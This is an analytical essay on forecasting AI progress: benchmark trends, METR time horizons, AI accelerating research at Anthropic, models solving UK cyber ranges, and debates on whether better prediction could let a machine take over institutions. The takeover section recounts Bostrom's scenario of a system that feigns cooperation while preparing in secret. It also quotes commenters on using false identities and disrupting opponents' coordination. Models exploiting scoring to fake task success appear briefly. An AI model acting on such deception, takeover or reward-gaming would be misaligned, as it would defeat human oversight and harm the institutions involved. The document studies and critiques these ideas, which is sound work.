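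Later work has mostly confirmed that averages are easier to predict than individual skills. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), by David Owen of Epoch AI, extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard tasks and 18 points for single tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, re-examined published results and found that task performance improved predictably in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to an experiment's setup could change the trend completely.

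### Why benchmark scores mislead

Since averages are more regular, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assigns each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, so that the model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

With this formula, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. This pattern is hard to see in percentage scores. Suppose the odds on a benchmark double every period, starting from a score of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Someone who sees the score rise from 2% to about 4% may expect two more points each period.

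| Periods | Odds of success | Score if the odds double | Score at two points a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 to 49 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 to 49 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 32 to 49 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 128 to 49 | 72% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 49 | 95% | 22% |

After five periods, the actual score is more than three times what the second person expects. Scores are also misleading near the top of the scale, where progress appears to stall even though the odds are still doubling.

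Real benchmarks are less regular than this. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% to about 41% during 2025, little more than one doubling of the odds. Todd gives a score of 94% for September 2026, which is about four and a half more doublings in nine months. Even a forecast that correctly used odds to extend the 2025 trend would have been far too low.

The combined index has been steadier, but its trend has changed too. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up to about twice its earlier rate in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. The index rose in a nearly straight line both before and after the change. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in 2023 would have been using a sound method but would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

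### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon avoids percentage scores by expressing capability in hours of human work. METR starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Then an AI model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of the task, the curve has the form

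P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The exponent b describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1 and h is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. When b = 1, the odds of success are h/t, so doubling the time horizon doubles the odds on every task, as in the benchmark example. METR then plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

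A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. It is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

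In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks, added others and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where available:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
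| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, so the figures in the first row share some data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a more recent fit for the period since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days and an interval of 104 to 158 days.

A forecaster's choice of starting year matters more than the statistical error. But even the error for a single starting year matters over three years, because a doubling time of 161 days gives about 110-fold growth and one of 107 days gives about 1,200-fold.

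The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it has no strict rule for choosing them. The tasks are also neater than most real work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result. METR found that AI models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. The professionals were new to each project, so they probably took longer than someone already working on it would.

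Some of these problems affect the level of the curve but not its slope. If every time horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would still be correct. The problems with long tasks are more serious because they affect only the newest models. They make the recent part of the trend, which forecasters most need, the least certain. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of that length as illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

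### Exponential curves and S-curves

No quantity of this kind can grow exponentially forever. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential, then straightens and levels off at a ceiling. A benchmark score follows an S-curve with a known ceiling of 100%. Time horizons have no known ceiling, and if there is one, it is very hard to estimate from the early data. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that also start at 1 and initially double every period.

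| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 7,572 |

After five periods, the two S-curves differ by 3%, although one ceiling is 100 times as high as the other. METR's estimates for individual models can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they could not reveal such a difference. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and because when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. That instability is a good reason not to guess at a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

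Forecasting when growth will slow requires looking at what drives it. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. They judged electricity supply to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production. Text may run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on training in which models attempt tasks with checkable answers, which needs less human text but a lot of compute.

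The financial limit on these trends is easier to calculate. The revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Most of the speed-up came from Anthropic, whose revenue grew about tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is still small compared with the American economy, but three more years of eightfold growth would make it larger than that economy, so growth has to slow before then unless AI vastly enlarges the economy. If investment in compute follows revenue, its growth will have to slow too, but the time horizon could still double many times within those three years.

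### When AI speeds up AI research

Trends can also accelerate. If AI does part of AI research, better AI speeds up the research, which leads to better AI sooner. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The survey measured progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as the extra compute developers would have needed for the same results without them.

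A year later, METR examined the question at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

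*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

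The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

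In a November 2026 comment on the discussion page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered an alternative explanation, that Anthropic may have started training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance were adding a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

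Another commenter redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone does not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models could be read as showing just one jump, but says the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

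These explanations lead to very different forecasts. If Anthropic has had a one-off doubling in its rate of progress, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in the next three years. If AI is driving the speed-up and the rate doubles again each year, it will make 14 years' worth: two in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. The two forecasts are the same for the first year, and Anthropic's data cover only about one year.

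Whether the speed-up can compound depends on how much of research AI can speed up. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that engineers with AI help can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days but must still wait for computers to run it. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them 12 times as productive. Suppose they used to spend 45% of a project's time on their own work and 55% waiting for experiments. Doing their own work 12 times as fast would make the whole project 1.7 times as fast. Even doing it infinitely fast would raise this only to 1.8, so on these assumptions nearly all of the possible gain has already happened.

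But the 55% need not stay fixed, because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and needs fewer of them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. The figure of 12 also deserves little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and considered it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

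METR's estimate surprised most forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

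Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Extending recent trends in several ways gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This last result is the least convincing, because it relies on the most extreme runs of a model that had just made a large error. The trend extensions don't have this weakness, but several use Anthropic's internal data, so they are not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues also say they don't yet know why their model was wrong.

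Google's experience has been different, at least until recently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI may have begun to speed up the research more in the weeks between, or Google may have a higher standard for "significant" in a safety report, where the finding can call for new precautions, than in a product interview.

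Informed people outside the AI companies disagree about how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He had argued earlier that better algorithms come from large experiments as well as clever ideas, so a lab full of AI researchers would still be short of compute.

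Mathematics is a poor guide to whether AI research will keep speeding up, because a proof needs hardly any experiments. If Erdil is right about experiments, AI could keep solving famous mathematical problems without AI research speeding up much further. A better sign would be whether Anthropic's rate of progress keeps rising through 2027 or settles at about twice the earlier rate.

### When the tests run out

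Detecting such a change requires tests that the best models can't yet pass. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had trouble building them fast enough. It tests hacking skills with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, as dig.watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

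AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

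| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company might therefore be harder to break into. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the range was not trivial.

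Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy without producing a score in between, so its pass rates can't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra, or how much harder a network either model could handle. Even a perfect record is an imprecise measure of reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of winning 12 runs out of 12. Time and cost are more informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much of each as GPT-6 Astra. At METR's post-2023 rate, time horizons on software tasks more than double in five months, so a test that takes that long to build has to be well beyond current models when work on it starts.

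Some harder tests remain, such as the security company Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges. That leaves room to measure future models, but scores of zero give forecasters no trend to extend and don't show how close a model is to solving an Elite challenge.

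## How better prediction could give machines power over institutions

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists six abilities that he thought a machine could use to take control of the world: hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom called such an ability a "superpower" only if the machine is much better at it than the rest of civilization combined. A machine with enough superpowers would have a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

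Most of these abilities depend heavily on prediction. A hacker has to anticipate how a network will respond to an intrusion, and a manipulator has to anticipate how a person will react to a message. The argument that better prediction leads to power has four steps:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal.
2. Machines can become much better at this than people.
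3. A machine that is better at predicting rivals, markets and officials can make better plans than they can.
4. Many small advantages accumulate into control.

Kaj Sotala (2017) defends the view of intelligence as prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and argues from research on human experts that machines could predict better than people. Bostrom describes how a machine might use such abilities to gain control. In his scenario, a system that helps with AI research becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly.

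### Intelligence as prediction

Sotala starts from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment after each action. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in every computable environment. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program.

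To do well on this measure, an agent must learn from few observations which of its actions will bring the most reward. Sotala therefore treats intelligence as a kind of prediction. But an agent's success also depends on which actions it can take. For example, a chess player with only a king left can't win, even if they can predict every line of play perfectly.

### Why machines might predict better than people

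Human experts rely mostly on patterns they have learned. Sotala recounts a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire seemed wrong. It was too hot and too quiet, and water had little effect on it. The floor then collapsed, because the real fire was in a basement that the lieutenant didn't know about. At first he could not explain his decision and attributed it to extrasensory perception.

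People learn such patterns only if they find out whether their judgments were right. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and psychiatrists, court judges, intelligence analysts and stock brokers among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather, but intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right. This is a problem for the argument, because a machine would need to be good at the analyst's job to out-plan a government. Sotala replies that a field's predictability depends partly on the tools available. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

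The most relevant evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical forecasting tournament that made superforecasters famous. At the end of the first year, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.185 for other participants. (Sotala's figures are twice as high because the tournament used a scale from 0 to 2.) Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. A popular claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30% has weaker support, because it comes from a newspaper columnist who quoted an unnamed participant in the project.

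Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Sotala suggests that a machine could handle many more, and could research each possibility in parallel while keeping track of the whole question. But superforecasters probably didn't consider far more factors than other people did. Their success shows that ordinary forecasters could improve a lot, but it is weaker evidence of how far a machine could surpass the best ones.

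Sotala also argues that the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit human intelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that point. Machines may also not need much practice in the world. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents, and the internet holds a huge record of how people behave. But people's reactions to past events may be a poor guide to how they would react to a machine's new tactics.

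Sotala concludes that the world is too unpredictable for any single plan to cover every possibility, but that a machine could keep revising its plans faster than its opponents could respond. Similarly, strong chess players beat weaker ones even though they cannot calculate the whole game from the first move.

### How a small edge accumulates

Suppose a machine bets at even odds on events that it predicts correctly 54% of the time, and stakes 8% of its wealth each time. (At even odds, the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 54% − 46%.) A single bet increases its wealth by 0.64% on average and leaves it poorer 46% of the time. After 1,000 independent bets it will typically have won 540 and lost 460, which multiplies its median wealth by

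1.08^540 × 0.92^460 ≈ 25.

The chance that it has lost money overall falls to about 11%.

This result depends on the machine estimating its accuracy correctly. If it estimates that it is right 54% of the time but the true figure is 52%, the same stakes leave its median wealth almost unchanged after 1,000 bets. If it has no edge, it typically loses 96% of its money. The bets must also be independent, because a thousand bets that all depend on the same interest-rate decision amount to one large bet.

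This growth also requires someone to keep taking the other side of the bets. Under the formula, one dollar grows to about $80 trillion after 10,000 bets, which is more than any market could pay out. Even with an edge, a trader's wealth stops growing at this rate once the trader is large enough to move prices or scare off counterparties.

Some of the contests that institutions face are much more like the thousand bets than others.

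| Contest | Number of attempts | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Thousands a day | A small loss, if the stakes are small |
| Cyber operations | Many targets and many methods | Usually low, unless the defender traces the attack |
| Small negotiations, such as supply contracts | Hundreds or thousands a year | A slightly worse deal |
| A national election | One every few years | Years out of office |
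| A war | Very few | Possibly everything |

In the first three cases, a machine can learn from quick feedback and survive its mistakes. But a machine that raises its chance of winning a war from 50% to 54% still has a 46% chance of losing, and if it loses, it may not get another try.

But a war or an election contains many smaller contests. If a war consisted of 101 independent battles and the side that won most of them won the war, a side with a 54% chance in each battle would have a 79% chance of winning the war. With 1,001 battles, its chance would be over 99%. Real battles are far from independent, because a wrong assumption about an enemy's morale or an ally's loyalty can affect all of them. An election campaign can improve thousands of decisions about which voters to contact and still lose because of a recession. Better prediction would help most with the repeated parts of such contests,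 and much less with the decision to start a war.

### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

If a machine did have such an edge in prediction, its opponents would struggle to prepare because they could not foresee its plans. The novelist Vernor Vinge noticed this problem in fiction. He wrote that science-fiction authors who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own.

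*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof only rules out predicting every decision by thought alone. A beginner can still often predict a grandmaster's next move, for example when only one move is legal. People can also find out what a program will do by running a copy of it in the same situation, which doesn't take great intelligence. But running a copy doesn't help much when the system's behavior depends on conditions that the test can't reproduce.

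The outcome of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, which anyone can calculate from the ratings without understanding the moves. As a system becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its actions and more sure that it will achieve its goal, a combination researchers call Vingean uncertainty.

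Chess players know the rules and what counts as winning, but a government facing a machine might know neither the machine's goal nor all the methods available to it. Yampolskiy quotes researchers who compare the problem to people in the tenth century trying to anticipate the twentieth, when their descendants had the same kind of brain but had learned facts about the world that were unknown before.

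Some limits would still be predictable. Bostrom argued that competing machines would follow economic incentives, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics rule some things out. Defenders can also prepare for harmful outcomes without foreseeing how a machine would cause them. For example, offline backups of a bank's accounts help it recover whether an attacker exploits a software flaw or deceives an employee. But defenders have to know which outcomes to guard against, and a backup doesn't help if a machine persuades the bank to make the wrong decision.

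### Benthall's growth model

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, disputes that a machine could rapidly improve its own predictions in the first place. Bostrom had described the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Part of the effort comes from the system itself, so O = αI + β, where β is the contribution of outside researchers. If R is a constant k, then

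dI/dt = (αI + β)/k,

and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that improvement may become harder as the easy discoveries run out. If difficulty also rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (α₁I + β₁)/(α₂I + β₂).

As I becomes large, the right-hand side approaches the constant α₁/α₂. Intelligence then increases by about the same amount each period, so growth is linear.

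Benthall's reason for expecting difficulty to rise is a model of prediction as Bayesian inference. A predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and updates it with data:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D)

A system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, meaning what it assumes before seeing the data, but it has no intelligent way to do so without data. It could get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from outside the system. Benthall concludes that a system could not improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code.

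But a ceiling matters only if a system is close to it, and Benthall does not estimate how close present systems are. The linear result also depends on difficulty rising exactly in step with effort. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with intelligence starting at 1 and growing at the same initial rate in each case.

| Effort proportional to | Difficulty proportional to | Intelligence after ten periods |
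|---|---|---|
| I | Constant | 22,000 |
| I | √I | 36 |
| I | I | 11 |
| I² | I | 22,000 |

In the last row, growth is exponential again even though improvement keeps getting harder. Effort could rise this fast if more capable systems both did more of the research and earned more money to buy hardware.

Something like this has happened at AI companies. Language models get harder to improve, since each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the training loss only slightly. Yet their time horizons have kept growing exponentially, because companies used their growing revenue and investment to buy more computing power and researchers found better methods. A system that obtains more hardware is not bound by Benthall's limit on speed, at least until electricity, chips or money run short.

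Benthall's argument about data is weakest for mathematics and software, where answers can be checked and training requires little contact with the outside world. AlphaGo similarly improved by playing against itself. The argument is strongest for politics, where a machine would have to predict well to out-plan a government. A prediction about how a cabinet will react to a crisis can be checked only against a real cabinet in a real crisis.

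Benthall concedes that the model is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. The model implies that regulators who control hardware and data may have more influence over AI than the people who design algorithms. The importance of computing power since then supports this. Benthall also accepts for the sake of argument that exponential growth would give a system a decisive advantage, but this doesn't follow if its rivals grow exponentially too. If two companies' systems both double in capability every six months and one company is three months ahead, its system stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other.

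### Opponents who adapt

People change their behavior when they notice that someone is exploiting it. In the betting example, if this lowers the machine's accuracy from 54% to 52% and it keeps staking 8%, its median wealth stops growing. Sotala would reply that a machine can learn the new pattern too, and faster than people can change it again. The machine's advantage would then depend on how quickly each side notices what the other is doing.

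Opponents can also act at random. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a coin wins half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is. Tax authorities and border police use random checks for a similar reason.

But randomness protects only against prediction. If an inspector can visit only one of ten sites each month and chooses it at random, a cheat at any one site still has a 90% chance of escaping inspection that month. Acting at random also works badly when one choice is much better than the others, so a central bank, for example, can't set interest rates that way.

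### Resources and legal authority

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that much greater intelligence need not bring much greater power. Bostrom thought a fairly small increase in brain size had given humans control over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

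Even a very productive machine would start with a small share of the world's resources. In the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, equivalent to $10 trillion, it would have only a modest share of world output. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, so it would need to grow about 150-fold, rather than 10,000-fold, to reach $10 trillion.

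Christiano also thought that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take over. A week later, the reading group discussed an AI that gathered trillions of dollars by consistently winning in financial markets. One commenter replied that the world would shut the stock markets rather than tolerate this. Wealth depends on courts and banks that recognize it, and a government can freeze an account without being able to predict the market.

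But a government can respond only if it notices the danger and is willing to act. A trading system inside an ordinary investment fund may look like any other successful business for years, and its owners would have lawyers and political allies. In the discussion with Christiano, the commenter diegocaleiro argued that a machine would not need to control half the economy, because it could concentrate on a few targets such as armed forces, create false identities so that nobody could hold it responsible, and stop its opponents from coordinating. Christiano thought AI could give someone a decisive advantage if its capabilities jumped quickly and took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to expect this from slower progress.

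Commenters in the same discussion disagree about whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a precedent. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred men, and some commenters saw this as proof that a small group with better technology can defeat millions of people. Others pointed out that much of the Spanish success was due to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that a machine could have allies too, and that a takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of which was following the machine's advice. The conquests do show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents, but they provide little evidence about how much of that success came from better prediction.

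A machine with no legal authority could also gain influence through officials who trust it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which explains how a decision will improve some measurable result, from an AI chief executive, whose strategy nobody can check until it has been carried out. They doubt that company boards would blindly trust a machine as chief executive. That seems right for an untested system. But after an adviser has made a thousand good recommendations on small matters, people might stop checking its advice on large ones, even though success at small decisions is weak evidence of skill at large ones.

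### Institutions that use the same AI

Barak and Edelman's main objection is that people facing such a machine would have AI of their own to help them. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years. They think the contest that matters is between long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI, who could use it to make important software much harder to hack, for example. They expect the long-term system to have little advantage, partly because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead, so extra skill helps less with distant goals.

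As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. But chief executives of larger companies scored higher than those of smaller companies, who averaged as low as 0.4, so the tested skills may still help people run more complex organizations. The scores also reflect how voters and boards choose leaders, and they cover only the human range.

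Sotala cites evidence that ability matters even near the top of that range, at least in research. A long-running American study followed people in the top 1% for mathematical or verbal talent. Of the top quarter of this group, 3% became tenured professors at a leading university and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 0.4% and 3.8% of the bottom quarter. Both sets of data fit Barak and Edelman's view that superior intelligence is more useful in science and engineering than in leadership. A machine that was much better at science could gain power by inventing weapons or finding flaws in software, even if it were not an exceptional political strategist.

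Their distinction between the two kinds of AI is also becoming harder to draw. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games and other simple settings. Companies now use it to train models that complete software tasks lasting many hours. These models are still far short of carrying out a strategy over years, but it no longer makes sense to assume useful AI will do only small, separate pieces of work.

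Whether AI help is enough depends on how good the help is. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone, but that advantage disappeared as programs improved. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 7*, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program, Rybka (rated about 3050), lost a match to Stockfish (rated 3290) playing alone, by 3.5 points to 0.5. Based on their ratings, Stockfish would be expected to score about 3.2 out of four against Rybka alone, so the grandmaster's help made no visible difference, though four games are too few to be sure.

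An institution therefore needs AI about as good as its opponent's, and must let it act quickly enough to matter. A new model can succeed every time at a task where the previous generation always failed, as happened on the Zero Energy hacking test. A hospital whose security staff had only the older model might overlook weaknesses that an attacker with the newer one would find. Buying the newer model would help only if the hospital could also repair its systems before the attack.

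## Limits on what any forecaster can predict

A machine can predict better than people only where better prediction is possible. In some systems, tiny errors that nobody can remove grow until they make any forecast useless. Researchers can prove this for simple physical systems, but not for elections or wars. They also disagree about how close the best human forecasters already are to the limit.

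### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small errors in predicting it grow exponentially. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast these errors grow on a simplified pinball table. Three disks sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball never slows down.

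Let R be the radius of each disk and L the gap between any two of them. If the ball's path would pass a distance b to one side of a disk's center, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side of the first. It hits at an angle that differs by dθ, where

db = R cos θ dθ.

A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so after the bounce the two paths differ in direction by 2dθ. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2L dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, this new distance is at least

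(2L/R) × db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10^−10 meters, it reaches at least 5^12 × 10^−10 meters, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits a disk in the center, the other misses it.

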